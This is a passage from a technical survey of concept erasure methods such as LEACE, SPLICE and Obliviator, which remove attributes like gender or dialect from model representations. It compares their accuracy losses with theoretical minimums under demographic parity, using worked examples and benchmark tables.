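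They also prove a guarantee for imperfect reconstruction. If small changes in X never correspond to large changes in U, a small reconstruction error means that someone with Z and the attribute can recover U with a small error. The guarantee doesn't cover predictions by a customer who receives only Z, because it assumes access to the attribute as well. But squared error depends on distances between vectors, so it discourages the arbitrary pairings that mutual information permits. This may help explain why, in tests on real text, the method kept more accuracy in predicting profession than earlier nonlinear methods at similar leakage.

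### Guarantees for tasks nobody has named

Lechner and colleagues call Zemel and colleagues' goal of one fair representation for every vendor "basically a futile effort" and give two main reasons.

One problem with reusing a representation across tasks is that the population can change. Any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer must give some women a different answer from some men. In a population made up only of those women and those men, the parity gap is 100%. So no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population.

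The surgeon-and-nurse pairing stops hiding gender under a much milder change. One value of Z stands for female nurses and male surgeons, and the other for female surgeons and male nurses. In the original population, Z is independent of gender. At a hospital where 70% of both women and men are surgeons, there is no base-rate gap, but the first value covers 30% of the women and 70% of the men. If there are equal numbers of women and men, someone can guess gender from Z correctly 70% of the time.

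Lechner and colleagues prove a worst-case result, and a small shift does less harm. If the distribution of Z shifts by at most 0.05 in total variation distance within each group, the triangle inequality limits the new parity gap to 0.1. But whoever releases the vectors can't guarantee even a shift that small without knowing who will apply to each customer.

Their other result concerns conditional independence, which forces no loss when there is only one label. Suppose Z must determine both whether someone is a surgeon and whether they are a manager, and every classifier on Z must satisfy equalized odds for both labels. A classifier that predicts "manager" must then satisfy equalized odds with respect to "surgeon", and vice versa. For each combination of the two labels, we can then compute the share of women who have it divided by the share of men who have it.

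1. Among surgeons, women and men must be equally likely to be managers, and likewise among nurses. The ratio therefore can't depend on whether someone is a manager.
2. Among managers, women and men must be equally likely to be surgeons, and likewise among everyone else. The ratio therefore can't depend on profession either.
3. If all four combinations occur, the ratio is the same for all of them. The shares add up to 1 in both groups, so the ratio must be 1, and neither label can have a base-rate gap.

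If either label has a gap, no representation can meet both requirements and allow perfect accuracy on both tasks. One exception, missing from the published theorem, is when one label is the reverse of the other, such as "surgeon" and "nurse" in a population of only surgeons and nurses. A designer can still make Z independent of gender among people who share the same combination of labels, but this does not guarantee equalized odds for each label separately, and it requires knowing both labels in advance.

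*Fair Representation* (2021) gives a less pessimistic result for seven measures of group fairness when the tasks are unknown. It proves that a representation can guarantee all seven exactly whenever they are compatible, and approximately otherwise.

McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, also settle for caps on unfairness. In their scheme, a data producer cleans the data without knowing the task, a data user trains on the result, and a regulator checks the producer's guarantees. One guarantee converts leakage in bits into the largest parity gap that any later decision can have. For groups of equal size,

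parity gap ≤ 1 − 2 · e

where e is the error rate, at most ½, at which a yes/no guess has an entropy of 1 − I(A; Z) bits. A leakage of 0.119 bits gives e = 0.3 and a cap of 0.4, exactly the gap that results when Z is the profession itself. The cap falls slowly. A leakage of only 0.01 bits still allows a parity gap of almost 12 percentage points.

Another guarantee limits the harm to tasks that the producer has never seen. It assumes that the cleaned vectors have the same format as the originals and that a user's predictor is smooth, meaning that its predicted probabilities for any two vectors differ by no more than the distance between them. The predictor's average error then rises by at most the average distance that cleaning moves the vectors. Unlike a count of retained bits, this guarantee protects usefulness, because scrambling the pairing between original and cleaned vectors would move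 them a long way.

A smooth predictor's error can't rise much unless the vectors move far, so the parity bound also implies a minimum distance that complete erasure must move them. If a smooth predictor could tell surgeons from nurses perfectly before erasure, its error afterwards must be at least 20%, so the vectors must move by at least 0.2 on average. A producer who erases gender completely therefore can't promise a small loss on every task.

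McNamara and colleagues call the remaining cost the *cost of mistrust*. It compares a user who gets only cleaned data with a trusted user who sees everything and balances accuracy against fairness. The cost is zero if the trusted user would make the same decision about all people whose cleaned data are identical. In their experiments on census and COMPAS data, stronger erasure increased both this cost and the reconstruction error, but the error in predicting income or reoffending rose only slightly. They suggest that inputs unrelated to the attribute were enough to predict the target. They estimated the fairness caps with trained networks, which may understate leakage.

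## Linear erasure and the information it leaves

Complete erasure requires knowing how each group's vectors are distributed, and a company usually has only a sample. Many practical erasure methods are therefore designed for linear guardedness, which depends only on averages and covariances. LEACE achieves it with the smallest possible edit, often with almost no loss of accuracy. One reason the loss is small is that nonlinear predictors can still recover gender from the edited vectors.

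### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* proves that these conditions are equivalent:

- The average vector is the same in every group.
- Every coordinate has zero covariance with the attribute.
- No linear predictor of the attribute has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.

A loss is convex if its value at the average of two scores never exceeds the average of its values at those two scores. Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex.

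1. The covariance between a coordinate and membership of a group equals the group's share of the population times the difference between the group's average and the overall average. If one is zero, so is the other.
2. A linear predictor's average score in a group is its score at the group's average vector. By convexity, its average loss in the group is at least the loss at that average score. If all groups have the same average vector, one constant guess for everybody does at least as well.
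3. Conversely, start from the best constant guess and give one coordinate a tiny weight. Cross-entropy then changes at a rate proportional to the covariance between that coordinate and the attribute. If the covariance isn't zero, a small weight with the right sign beats the constant guess.

Many linear maps make the averages equal, including one that sends every vector to the same point. LEACE chooses the map that moves the vectors least, measured by average squared distance:

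1. **Whiten.** Subtract the overall average and rescale the data so that every direction has variance 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
2. **Project.** Remove the directions in which the vectors covary with the attribute. With two groups there is at most one, as He and colleagues note.
3. **Unwhiten.** Undo the rescaling and add the average back.

For two groups, or any attribute that is a single number, these steps reduce to one formula. Let Â be the best linear prediction of A from X. Then

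Z = X − Cov(X, A) / Var(Â) · (Â − E[Â])

LEACE predicts gender from the vector, then subtracts from each coordinate the part that this prediction explains. Fitting the eraser requires gender labels, but applying it to new vectors doesn't.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each biography in the surgeon-and-nurse population has a vector with two coordinates. The first is 1 for men and −1 for women, and the second is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses. Both have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.4.

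The correlation stretches the data along a diagonal, and whitening makes the spread equal in all directions. The direction that covaries with gender is then gender itself, and the perpendicular one is profession minus 0.4 times gender. LEACE removes the first and keeps the second:

| | Number | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeons | 150 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.4) |
| Female nurses | 350 | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.6) |
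| Male surgeons | 350 | (1, 1) | (0, 0.6) |
| Male nurses | 150 | (1, −1) | (0, −1.4) |

The second coordinate now averages zero for both women and men. A logistic regression trained to predict gender from it returns 50% for everybody. But all four kinds of people still have different vectors, so anyone who can look up the four values knows each person's gender.

Even a single cut-off reveals some information, since guessing "man" whenever the second coordinate is positive is correct for 700 of the 1,000 people. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers only convex losses and the share of wrong guesses isn't one.

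### Equal average scores are not equal decisions

*LEACE* also proves that linear guardedness is equivalent to "statistical parity" for linear predictors. Elsewhere that term often means demographic parity, but here the definition is

E[f(Z) | A = a] = E[f(Z)] for every group a

where f(Z) is the predictor's numerical score. The average score must be the same in every group, but the share of people whose score exceeds a cut-off need not be.

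In the example, a classifier that predicts "surgeon" whenever the second coordinate is positive gets every profession right. It labels 30% of the women and 70% of the men as surgeons, so it violates demographic parity by 40 percentage points even though the average scores are equal. The minimum of 200 mistakes therefore doesn't apply to it.

The two requirements coincide, for example, when both groups' vectors follow normal distributions with the same covariances. Equal averages then make the distributions identical, so linear guardedness amounts to complete erasure.

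### The cost for a linear label

Linear erasure increases the squared error of linear predictors by an amount that can be calculated exactly. Suppose the label Y is a linear function of X, so a linear predictor makes no errors before erasure.

1. A linear function of X that is uncorrelated with A passes through LEACE unchanged, because the subtracted term in the formula is zero. Every linear function of Z is also uncorrelated with A. Linear predictors on Z are therefore exactly the linear functions of X that are uncorrelated with A.
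2. The difference between A and Â is uncorrelated with every linear function of X, since otherwise a better linear prediction would exist. So Cov(Y, A) = Cov(Y, Â), and being uncorrelated with A is the same as being uncorrelated with Â.
3. Split Y into the part that a linear regression on Â explains and a remainder that is uncorrelated with Â. A linear predictor on Z can recover the remainder but none of the explained part.

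The explained variance therefore falls by

Cov(Y, A)² / Var(Â)

The fall in explained variance, as a share of the variance in Y, is ρ² / R², where ρ is the correlation between the label Y and the attribute, and R² is the share of the attribute's variance that the best linear prediction from X explains. If Y is not exactly linear in X, the first formula still gives the fall in explained variance if we replace Y with its best linear prediction from X.

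Because of the division by R², the loss from erasure at a given correlation is larger when the vector contains less linear information about gender. With a correlation of 0.4, the loss is 16% of the variance if the vector determines gender linearly, 32% if R² is 0.5, and 100% if R² is 0.16. In the last case, the vector's only linear evidence about gender is the label itself, so erasing gender also erases the label. If the vector also contains pronouns, the eraser can use them to correct for gender and keep most of the label.

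An eraser can preserve more information if it is given each person's gender. *LEACE* includes an "oracle" version that regresses the vectors on the attribute and subtracts the fitted part, which for two groups shifts each group's mean to the common average. The lost share is then only ρ², regardless of how much the vector reveals about gender. However, this version requires the attribute for every new vector.

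### Comparison with the squared-correlation bound

The oracle's loss, ρ² · Var(Y), equals the minimum that Zhao and colleagues proved for squared error. That minimum applies even to nonlinear predictors, provided the average value of A is the same for every value of Z. Their theorem assumes that the label and the attribute are each a linear function of some fixed set of features of X. If those features are the vector's own coordinates, R² is 1 and LEACE's loss for linear predictors equals the minimum.

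When X determines the label Y but not the attribute A, their general bound is Cov(Y, A)² divided by the variance of the best prediction of A from X, linear or not. This variance is at least as large as that of the best linear prediction, so the bound never exceeds LEACE's cost. The two are equal when the best prediction is linear.

Matching the bound doesn't make LEACE an optimal complete eraser, however. In the example, the shares of the variance in profession that different users lose are:

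| | Lost variance |
|---|---|
| Squared-correlation bound for complete erasure | 16% |
| LEACE, with a linear predictor | 16% |
| LEACE, with any predictor | 0% |
| Complete erasure by matching ranks | 40% |

Every complete eraser loses at least 40% of the variance here, because the concavity argument that gave a minimum of 0.4 bits also applies to variance. The squared-correlation bound is correct but lower than this minimum, so no complete eraser can reach it for this population. Zhao and colleagues prove that a representation can reach the bound when the features are normally distributed. Uncorrelated variables are then independent, so LEACE erases the attribute completely with the smallest possible loss.

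They also derive the smallest loss when some of the attribute remains. If Z may explain a share α of the variance in A, with α no larger than ρ², their result simplifies to

smallest lost share = (ρ · √(1 − α) − √(α · (1 − ρ²)))²

With a correlation of 0.4, the minimum falls from 16% at α = 0 to 9.4% at α = 0.01 and 3.4% at α = 0.05. A small amount of leakage can therefore make a method look much less damaging than complete erasure.

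Zhao and colleagues compared their bound with four representations of 1,823 law students, with gender as the attribute and undergraduate grades as the label. The squared correlation between the two was about 3%. A plain neural network explained 0.022 of the roughly 0.041 variance in grades, and an adversarially trained one explained 0.018. That drop is more than three times the bound for complete erasure, although the share of gender's variance that the representations explained fell only from about 5% to 4%. The bound assumes that the representations determine gender. Because these explain so little of it, the true minimum loss could be many times higher, so the drop beyond the bound may not be excess loss.

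### Different projections can have the same loss

LEACE keeps the edit small but doesn't account for the task the vectors will be used for. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents SPLICE, which removes all covariance with the attribute but leaves the covariance between the vectors and a chosen label unchanged. Among the linear maps that do both, SPLICE makes the smallest edit. A linear map can do both only if, after whitening, the directions that covary with the label don't overlap with those that covary with the attribute.

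A third method, SAL, drops the directions that covary with the attribute without whitening first. In the two-dimensional example, let t be profession minus 0.4 times gender. All three methods put everyone on a line, at a position proportional to t:

| Method | Vector after erasure | Average squared edit |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | t · (0, 1) | 1.16 |
| SAL | t · (−0.34, 0.86) | 1.28 |
| SPLICE | t · (0.48, 1.19) | 1.38 |

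A classifier trained on any of these vectors can recover t by rescaling, so the choice of vector doesn't affect the classifier's predictions. Holstege and colleagues prove this in general. If two projections remove the same subspace, an invertible linear map converts the output of one into the output of the other. For any weights on the first output, there are therefore weights on the second that give identical predictions. If the training loss has a unique minimum and no penalty on large weights, training on either output leads to the same predictions.

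For a newly trained linear classifier, the unavoidable part of the loss depends only on what an eraser removes. Methods that remove more than necessary add excess loss. *LEACE* reports that, in a test on the language model BERT, its method erased part-of-speech tags by removing 17 dimensions. An older method, INLP, which repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the direction that classifier uses, removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly predictable.

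Penalising large weights breaks the equivalence, because a classifier needs large weights to use a signal that the eraser has shrunk. Holstege and colleagues tested this by predicting from a biography whether someone was a professor. They made the label match gender in up to 90% of the training data, then tested on data with no such correlation. At 90%, LEACE left 7% of the squared covariance between the vectors and the label, SAL left 0.1%, and SPLICE kept all of it by design. SPLICE was the most accurate as the correlation grew, and a test on toxic comments with language as the attribute gave similar results. When the researchers reduced the penalty, the differences on biographies disappeared, as the theorem predicts.

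### When later layers stay fixed

The choice of projection matters most when the downstream model is not retrained. In the two-dimensional example, a fixed classifier that gives gender three times as much weight as profession labels every man a surgeon and every woman a nurse before erasure. It gets every profession right after LEACE or SPLICE but every one wrong after SAL, because its score becomes −0.17 · t.

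The effect also appears on the full biography dataset with 28 professions, where Holstege and colleagues erased gender from BERT's last layer. The "gap" is the difference in true positive rates between men and women.

| Method | Accuracy, fixed classifier | Gap, fixed | Accuracy, retrained | Gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 81.3% | 14.2 points | 81.6% | 14.2 points |
| SAL | 78.4% | 13.3 points | 81.5% | 12.9 points |
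| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 points | 81.6% | 13.1 points |
| SPLICE | 81.1% | 12.4 points | 81.6% | 13.3 points |

With a fixed classifier, SAL lost three points of accuracy. LEACE lost only 0.2 points while removing the same subspace, so most of SAL's loss was avoidable. After the classifier was retrained, the methods were statistically indistinguishable. Erasure barely reduced accuracy, but most of the gap between men and women remained.

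Because retraining the last layer of a large language model is often impractical, Holstege and colleagues erased gender stereotypes from the last layer of three Llama models without retraining. They used prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured the odds that the next word would be "he" rather than "she". Each profession had a stereotype score, high for "plumber", and a factual score, high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They fitted the erasers on 219 professions and tested on 101 others, choosing test prompts for which the two scores were uncorrelated. The table shows the factor by which a one-unit increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he".

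| Model | Score | No erasure | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Factual | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

A value of 1 means the score has no effect, so all three methods removed the influence of stereotypes and slightly reversed it. SPLICE kept the most factual information. In Llama 3 8B the factual effect still fell by almost a third, although Holstege and colleagues write that SPLICE preserved or increased the model's use of facts. In the two Llama 2 models the factual effect rose well above its original level, which is also a distortion. This may have happened because SPLICE has to enlarge what remains of the label's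 signal to restore the original covariance, as it does in the two-dimensional example. When the researchers edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B instead of only the last one, the factual effect reached 78.

The researchers also tested the models on WinoBias, a set of sentences that each mention two professions and a pronoun. The model has to name the profession the pronoun refers to. Half of the 792 test sentences match gender stereotypes and half contradict them. SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of the three models, especially on sentences that contradict stereotypes. In Llama 2 7B, its accuracy fell as they edited more layers. The researchers have no theory that predicts when preserving the covariance will help.

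### How other predictors recover the attribute

*LEACE* reports that, on BERT and the biography dataset, erasure reduced a profession classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and its gap from 19.8 to 8.4 points. Retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 15.8 points. Linear guardedness doesn't rule this out, because a classifier that chooses among 28 professions isn't a linear predictor, even if it computes each profession's score linearly.

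Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell studied log-linear classifiers in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2023). A log-linear model computes a linear score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities, as logistic regression does. *LEACE* cites their work for the warning that, with more than two labels, these probabilities can leak the erased attribute to a second classifier trained on them.

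The two-dimensional example shows how. Suppose a user trains a log-linear classifier with four job titles, and it computes these scores from t:

| Job title | Score | Who gets this title |
|---|---|---|
| First | −3t − 2 | Male nurses |
| Second | −t | Female nurses |
| Third | t | Male surgeons |
| Fourth | 3t − 2 | Female surgeons |

Each score has the same average for women and men, as linear guardedness requires. But the classifier predicts the title with the highest score, a nonlinear step, and its prediction reveals each person's gender with certainty.

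A nonlinear predictor can also recover the attribute directly from the vectors. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives an example with two vectors in each group where a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE. In the earlier, more extreme example with two coin tosses, the attribute is 1 if the tosses differ. It has no covariance with either toss, so LEACE leaves the vectors unchanged. The measured cost is zero and every linear probe scores at chance, but comparing the two tosses reveals the attribute. Complete erasure would remove 1 of the 2 bits of information in the vectors.

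A small loss in task performance after linear erasure has two possible explanations. The label may have little to do with the attribute, so even complete erasure could reduce performance only slightly. Or the eraser may have left the attribute in a form that nonlinear predictors can recover. Task accuracy and linear probes can't distinguish these explanations, so nonlinear probes are needed.

Whether linear guardedness is enough depends on who uses the vectors. It may be enough for a company whose own software only computes linear scores, but it is weak protection against a stranger who can train any network on published vectors. *LEACE* cites research in which language models encode features in linear subspaces, which suggests that linear methods may work well inside such models. It also conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the vectors,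 unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

### Where linear erasure improved embeddings

Erasure can make vectors more useful when the attribute is a nuisance. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, studied *embeddings*, vectors that represent whole documents so that a computer can compare them. Documents often end up close together because they share a source or a language, not a subject. The researchers used LEACE to erase the source or language from ten embedding models. These are the results for one of them, multilingual E5-base:

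| Task | Erased attribute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match German and French summaries of a Swiss court case | Language | 17.8% | 74.8% |
| Match LexisNexis and Wikipedia summaries of a US Supreme Court case | Source | 18.8% | 34.1% |
| Match English and foreign-language news about an event | Language | 46.6% | 60.1% |
| Group congressional bills and newspaper articles by topic | Source | 24.0% | 37.5% |

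For the matching tasks, the figures measure how often the closest document was the right one, and for the last task, the share of documents that belonged to their group's main topic. Every model improved on these four tasks, but the gains varied widely.

Erasure can't add information to a vector, so these gains come from making existing information easier to use. A trained classifier can learn to ignore the direction that encodes language, but a plain similarity score counts every direction. The court summaries also have almost no base-rate gap, because the same kinds of cases appear in each language, so the theorems require little or no loss. Fan and colleagues found the largest gains where one direction accounted for much of the variation in the embeddings, and in the Swiss data that direction separated German from French almost perfectly.

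To look for hidden damage, they took erasers fitted on two of these datasets and applied them, using two embedding models, to unrelated benchmarks consisting of five legal search tasks, three news search tasks and eight sentence similarity tests. No search score fell by more than 0.009 out of a maximum of 1, and the similarity scores hardly changed. A cruder method, deleting the direction with the most variation, sometimes matched LEACE on the Supreme Court summaries but severely reduced scores on the legal search tasks.

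These checks are good evidence that LEACE did little general damage to the embeddings. They are weaker evidence about labels that correlate with the erased attribute, where the cost formula predicts a loss. In explaining the method, Fan and colleagues assume that a document's content is uncorrelated with its source, and they warn that LEACE could otherwise distort similarities between documents. Erasure also didn't help with English news articles from dozens of sources, many of which had only a handful of articles. An earlier study that used LEACE to remove information about a text's language from search embeddings had mixed results. Fan and colleagues suggest that matching a short query to a document may benefit less from erasure than matching two documents.

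## Nonlinear erasure compared with the bound on real text

A nonlinear eraser is meant to stop every kind of predictor from recovering the attribute. If it succeeds, no classifier later trained on the vectors can have a lower error than the minimum under demographic parity. Researchers test most nonlinear erasers on the same few sets of biographies and tweets, so we can estimate this minimum for these datasets and compare it with the reported losses.

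### The benchmarks

To build Bias in Bios, De-Arteaga and colleagues searched web pages for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 28 most common occupations. The largest group is professors, with 118,400 biographies, and the smallest is rappers, with 1,406. Later papers use slightly different copies. LabHC's copy on Hugging Face, for example, lacks 5,557 biographies that are no longer available.

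In the version that Akbari and colleagues used, 53.7% of the people are men. A probe that has learned nothing can reach 53.7% accuracy by always predicting "man", so papers treat this figure as chance. A classifier that always predicts "professor" is right about 30% of the time.

DIAL is a collection of tweets with two tasks, predicting whether a tweet is happy or sad and predicting whether it mentions another user. The attribute is whether the tweet is in African American or Standard American English. Papers call this attribute race, but Simai and colleagues point out that dialect is only a proxy and that the people who wrote the tweets did not report their race.

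### The minimum error for biographies

With 28 professions and two genders, the overall error under parity is at least the smaller group's share times the total variation distance between the profession distributions of women and men. *TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) reports that someone who knows only a person's profession can guess their gender correctly 62% of the time. This figure limits the range of possible distances, though computing the distance exactly requires the number of women and men in each profession.

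Consider 1,000 biographies, 537 of men and 463 of women.

1. The best guess for each profession is its more common gender. This guess is wrong about 380 people, so the smaller of the two gender counts, added up over all professions, is 380.
2. The total variation distance is 1 minus the overlap between the two distributions. To find the overlap, take the smaller of the women's share and the men's share in each profession, and add these up.
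3. Shares are counts divided by 463 for women and by 537 for men. The overlap is therefore at least 380/537 = 0.708 and at most 380/463 = 0.821.
4. The distance is between 0.179 and 0.292.

Multiplying by the women's share of 0.463 gives the minimum error:

0.463 · 0.179 = 8.3% and 0.463 · 0.292 = 13.5%

The exact minimum lies between these two figures. After complete erasure, no classifier can predict profession with more than 91.7% accuracy, and the true maximum could be as low as 86.5%.

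Classifiers on the original vectors don't reach that ceiling either. Simai and colleagues measured 80.5% accuracy with BERT, 83.4% with a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 84.8% with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. These classifiers' error rates are already above the minimum, so the theorem doesn't imply that erasure must lower accuracy.

The bound proves that many predictions must change. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained a classifier with 79.5% accuracy on BERT vectors and compared how often it predicted each profession for women and for men. The absolute differences add up to 0.57, which gives a total variation distance of 0.285. If we treat these predictions as the labels, then by the theorem any classifier satisfying parity must disagree with them on at least 0.463 · 0.285 = 13.2% of biographies. Accuracy falls by less than the share of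 changed predictions if some changes correct mistakes or replace one wrong profession with another.

### How Obliviator removes nonlinear dependence

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC is the sum of squared covariances between pairs of smooth functions, one of the vector and one of the attribute, chosen to covary as strongly as possible. It detects the attribute in the earlier example with two coin tosses, where ordinary covariance misses it, because a function that equals 1 when the tosses differ covaries perfectly with the attribute.

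In practice, HSIC compares similarities. For a sample of n texts, let K be a table of how similar each pair of vectors is, and L a table of how similar each pair of attribute labels is. Then

HSIC = trace(K · H · L · H) / n²

where H is a matrix that subtracts averages. The result is large if texts with similar vectors tend to share the attribute. With a suitable measure of similarity and unlimited data, it is zero only if the vector and the attribute are independent.

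Obliviator works in rounds:

1. **Train an encoder.** A small neural network transforms the vectors. Its training lowers the HSIC between its output and the attribute while raising the HSIC between its output and the original vectors, and between its output and the vectors from the previous round. The supervised version also raises the HSIC between the output and the task label.
2. **Realign the output.** Among functions of the output that have no covariance with the attribute, find those that covary most with the information to be kept. This is an eigenvalue problem, so it needs no further training. The values of the best functions become the new vector.
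3. **Repeat.** Train another encoder on the new vectors, and stop when probes for the attribute score close to chance.

The second step makes the useful information more prominent, so the next encoder is less likely to discard it. When Akbari and colleagues replaced the procedure with a single encoder, accuracy for both gender and profession fell and then oscillated, and erasure stayed incomplete.

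Probing the vectors after every round gives a trade-off curve, with the accuracy of predicting the attribute on one axis and the accuracy of predicting the task label on the other. Obliviator's curves reached near-chance accuracy for the attribute on all three tasks and stayed above the earlier methods throughout. The best earlier method left the attribute predictable by this many percentage points above chance:

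| BERT vectors | Mention | Sentiment | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors, erased without task labels | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| Vectors fine-tuned for the task, erased with task labels | 12 | 13 | 14 |

Task labels also affected the loss. On the two DIAL tasks, Obliviator removed race from the fine-tuned vectors with minimal loss when it had the labels, but lost noticeably more on the original vectors without them. Without task labels, an eraser has to preserve some of everything in a vector, and a yes/no label is a small part of that. On biographies, the labels made less difference to the loss on the original vectors, perhaps because 28 professions account for more of the variation among those vectors.

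For a given set of vectors, knowing the labels can't change the minimum loss. Any accuracy that the supervised version keeps and the unsupervised version loses at the same leakage is therefore loss above that minimum, caused by not specifying the task in advance.

### Accuracy lost on biographies

Saillenfest and Lemberger compared their own method, LEOPARD, with two earlier ones, FaRM and KRaM, which train a network to spread out the vectors within each group. LEOPARD instead projects the vectors onto fewer dimensions, chosen so that the distributions for women and men match. The number of dimensions sets the strength of the erasure. The versions below first apply linear erasure to BERT's 768-dimensional vectors.

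| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Reducing LEOPARD from 150 to 50 dimensions lowered gender accuracy by less than two points but profession accuracy by more than eleven. These results come from a standard probe in the scikit-learn library. Akbari and colleagues and Simai and colleagues used stronger probes, so their leakage figures aren't directly comparable.

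Simai and colleagues' method, which trains an encoder and decoder to reconstruct the original vector, lost much less than Obliviator when they compared the two at about the same gender accuracy. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without profession labels.

| Model | Profession accuracy before | Gender accuracy after | Profession accuracy after: Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy after: Obliviator |
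|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.5% | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | not reported | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 84.8% | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 83.4% | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Their method doesn't use profession labels, yet it kept more accuracy than the version of Obliviator that does. They attribute this to how each method preserves information. Obliviator is designed to keep HSIC with the original vectors high, but HSIC doesn't measure the amount of information. For example, shrinking all the vectors by a constant factor loses no information but can bring HSIC close to zero. Obliviator normalises its vectors, which prevents this problem, but it may still produce vectors that score higher on HSIC instead of vectors that contain more information.

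The comparison uses the best of five training runs for each method, so an ordinary run may do worse. On LLaMA, gender accuracy also remains more than nine points above chance. On BERT, the last part of the erasure caused a relatively large loss of profession accuracy. Extending training from 200 to 500 passes through the data lowered gender accuracy from 60.4% to 54.7% and profession accuracy from 76.3% to 72.3%.

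For BERT, the errors compare with the theorem's minimum of 8.3% to 13.5% as follows:

| Vectors | Profession error | Error above the minimum | Accuracy lost through erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 19.5% | no minimum applies | – |
| Simai and colleagues | 26% | 12–18 points | 6.5 points |
| Obliviator with profession labels | 39% | 25–31 points | 19.5 points |
| Obliviator without them | 44% | 30–36 points | 24.5 points |

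The third column overstates the damage from erasure, because much of that error existed before erasure. The theorem doesn't show that any of the loss in the last column is unavoidable, so all of it is excess loss in the strict sense. But the theorem doesn't account for how vague biographies affect the minimum loss, so the true unavoidable loss may be above zero.

Comparing methods also gives an upper limit on the unavoidable loss. Simai and colleagues kept 74% accuracy from the same BERT vectors at about the same measured leakage, so the unavoidable loss at that leakage is at most about 6.5 points. Obliviator therefore lost at least 13 points more than necessary when it used profession labels, and at least 18 more when it didn't. By the same reasoning, the unavoidable loss is at most about 8.5 points for DeepSeek and 2.4 points for LLaMA, at the leakage shown in the table. The barycenter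 formula for noisy data could narrow these ranges, given good estimates of how likely each profession is for each biography.

The remaining leakage can also lower the proven minimum error. If the best possible probe guessed gender with 56% accuracy, a few points above chance, the vectors of women and men could still be up to 0.18 apart in total variation distance. That is enough to cancel the lower estimate of the distance between their professions, 0.179, and reduce the proven minimum error from 8.3% to zero.

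### Tweets with a controlled base-rate gap

Akbari and colleagues ran an experiment on tweets in which the base-rate gap is known. They used vectors from DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emojis, and varied how strongly dialect correlated with sentiment in the sample. In the most skewed version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English. If the sample has equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, 80% of the African American English tweets are happy, compared with 20% of the others. The base-rate gap is then 0.6, and the minimum error under parity is half that, 30%.

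However, the reported accuracies seem to come from a balanced test set. Before erasure, the most skewed version had a parity gap of 37.5 points and a typical gap in true positive rates of 38.2 points. The two gaps should be nearly equal on balanced test data, but the parity gap would be about 51 points on test data with the same skew.

The minimum error is lower on a balanced test set. A classifier that removes the correlation with the fewest mistakes mislabels only happy tweets in African American English and sad tweets in Standard American English. These make up 80% of the skewed sample but only 50% of a balanced one, so an error of 30% on the skewed sample becomes 30% · 50/80 = 18.8% on the balanced one. The table shows both minimums and the measured accuracy before erasure and once Obliviator had reduced the accuracy of predicting race to 55%.

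| Happy tweets in African American English | Base-rate gap | Minimum error, skewed sample | Minimum error, balanced test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 0.9 points |
| 60% | 0.2 | 10% | 8.3% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 6.0 points |
| 70% | 0.4 | 20% | 14.3% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 11.3 points |
| 80% | 0.6 | 30% | 18.8% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 14.6 points |

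Both minimums assume complete erasure, but a race accuracy of 55% means some information about race remains. In every row, the error before erasure was already above the minimum for a balanced test set. Still, with the same model and erasure method, the measured loss grows with the base-rate gap, as the theory suggests.

Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to biased estimates of HSIC from a skewed sample. The base-rate gap offers a simpler explanation, because erasure would have to remove sentiment information from the skewed sample even if dependence were measured perfectly. If the real population is balanced, complete erasure there need not remove any sentiment information, and the loss comes from fitting the eraser to unrepresentative data. A company that collects its biographies from an unusually segregated source could lose accuracy in the same way.

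Akbari and colleagues report the dialect shares and label shares separately for the standard DIAL tasks. In the mention task, both are split evenly. In the sentiment task, 36.9% of tweets are in African American English and 54.6% are labeled happy. These shares don't determine the base-rate gap, which depends on how often each dialect and label occur together.

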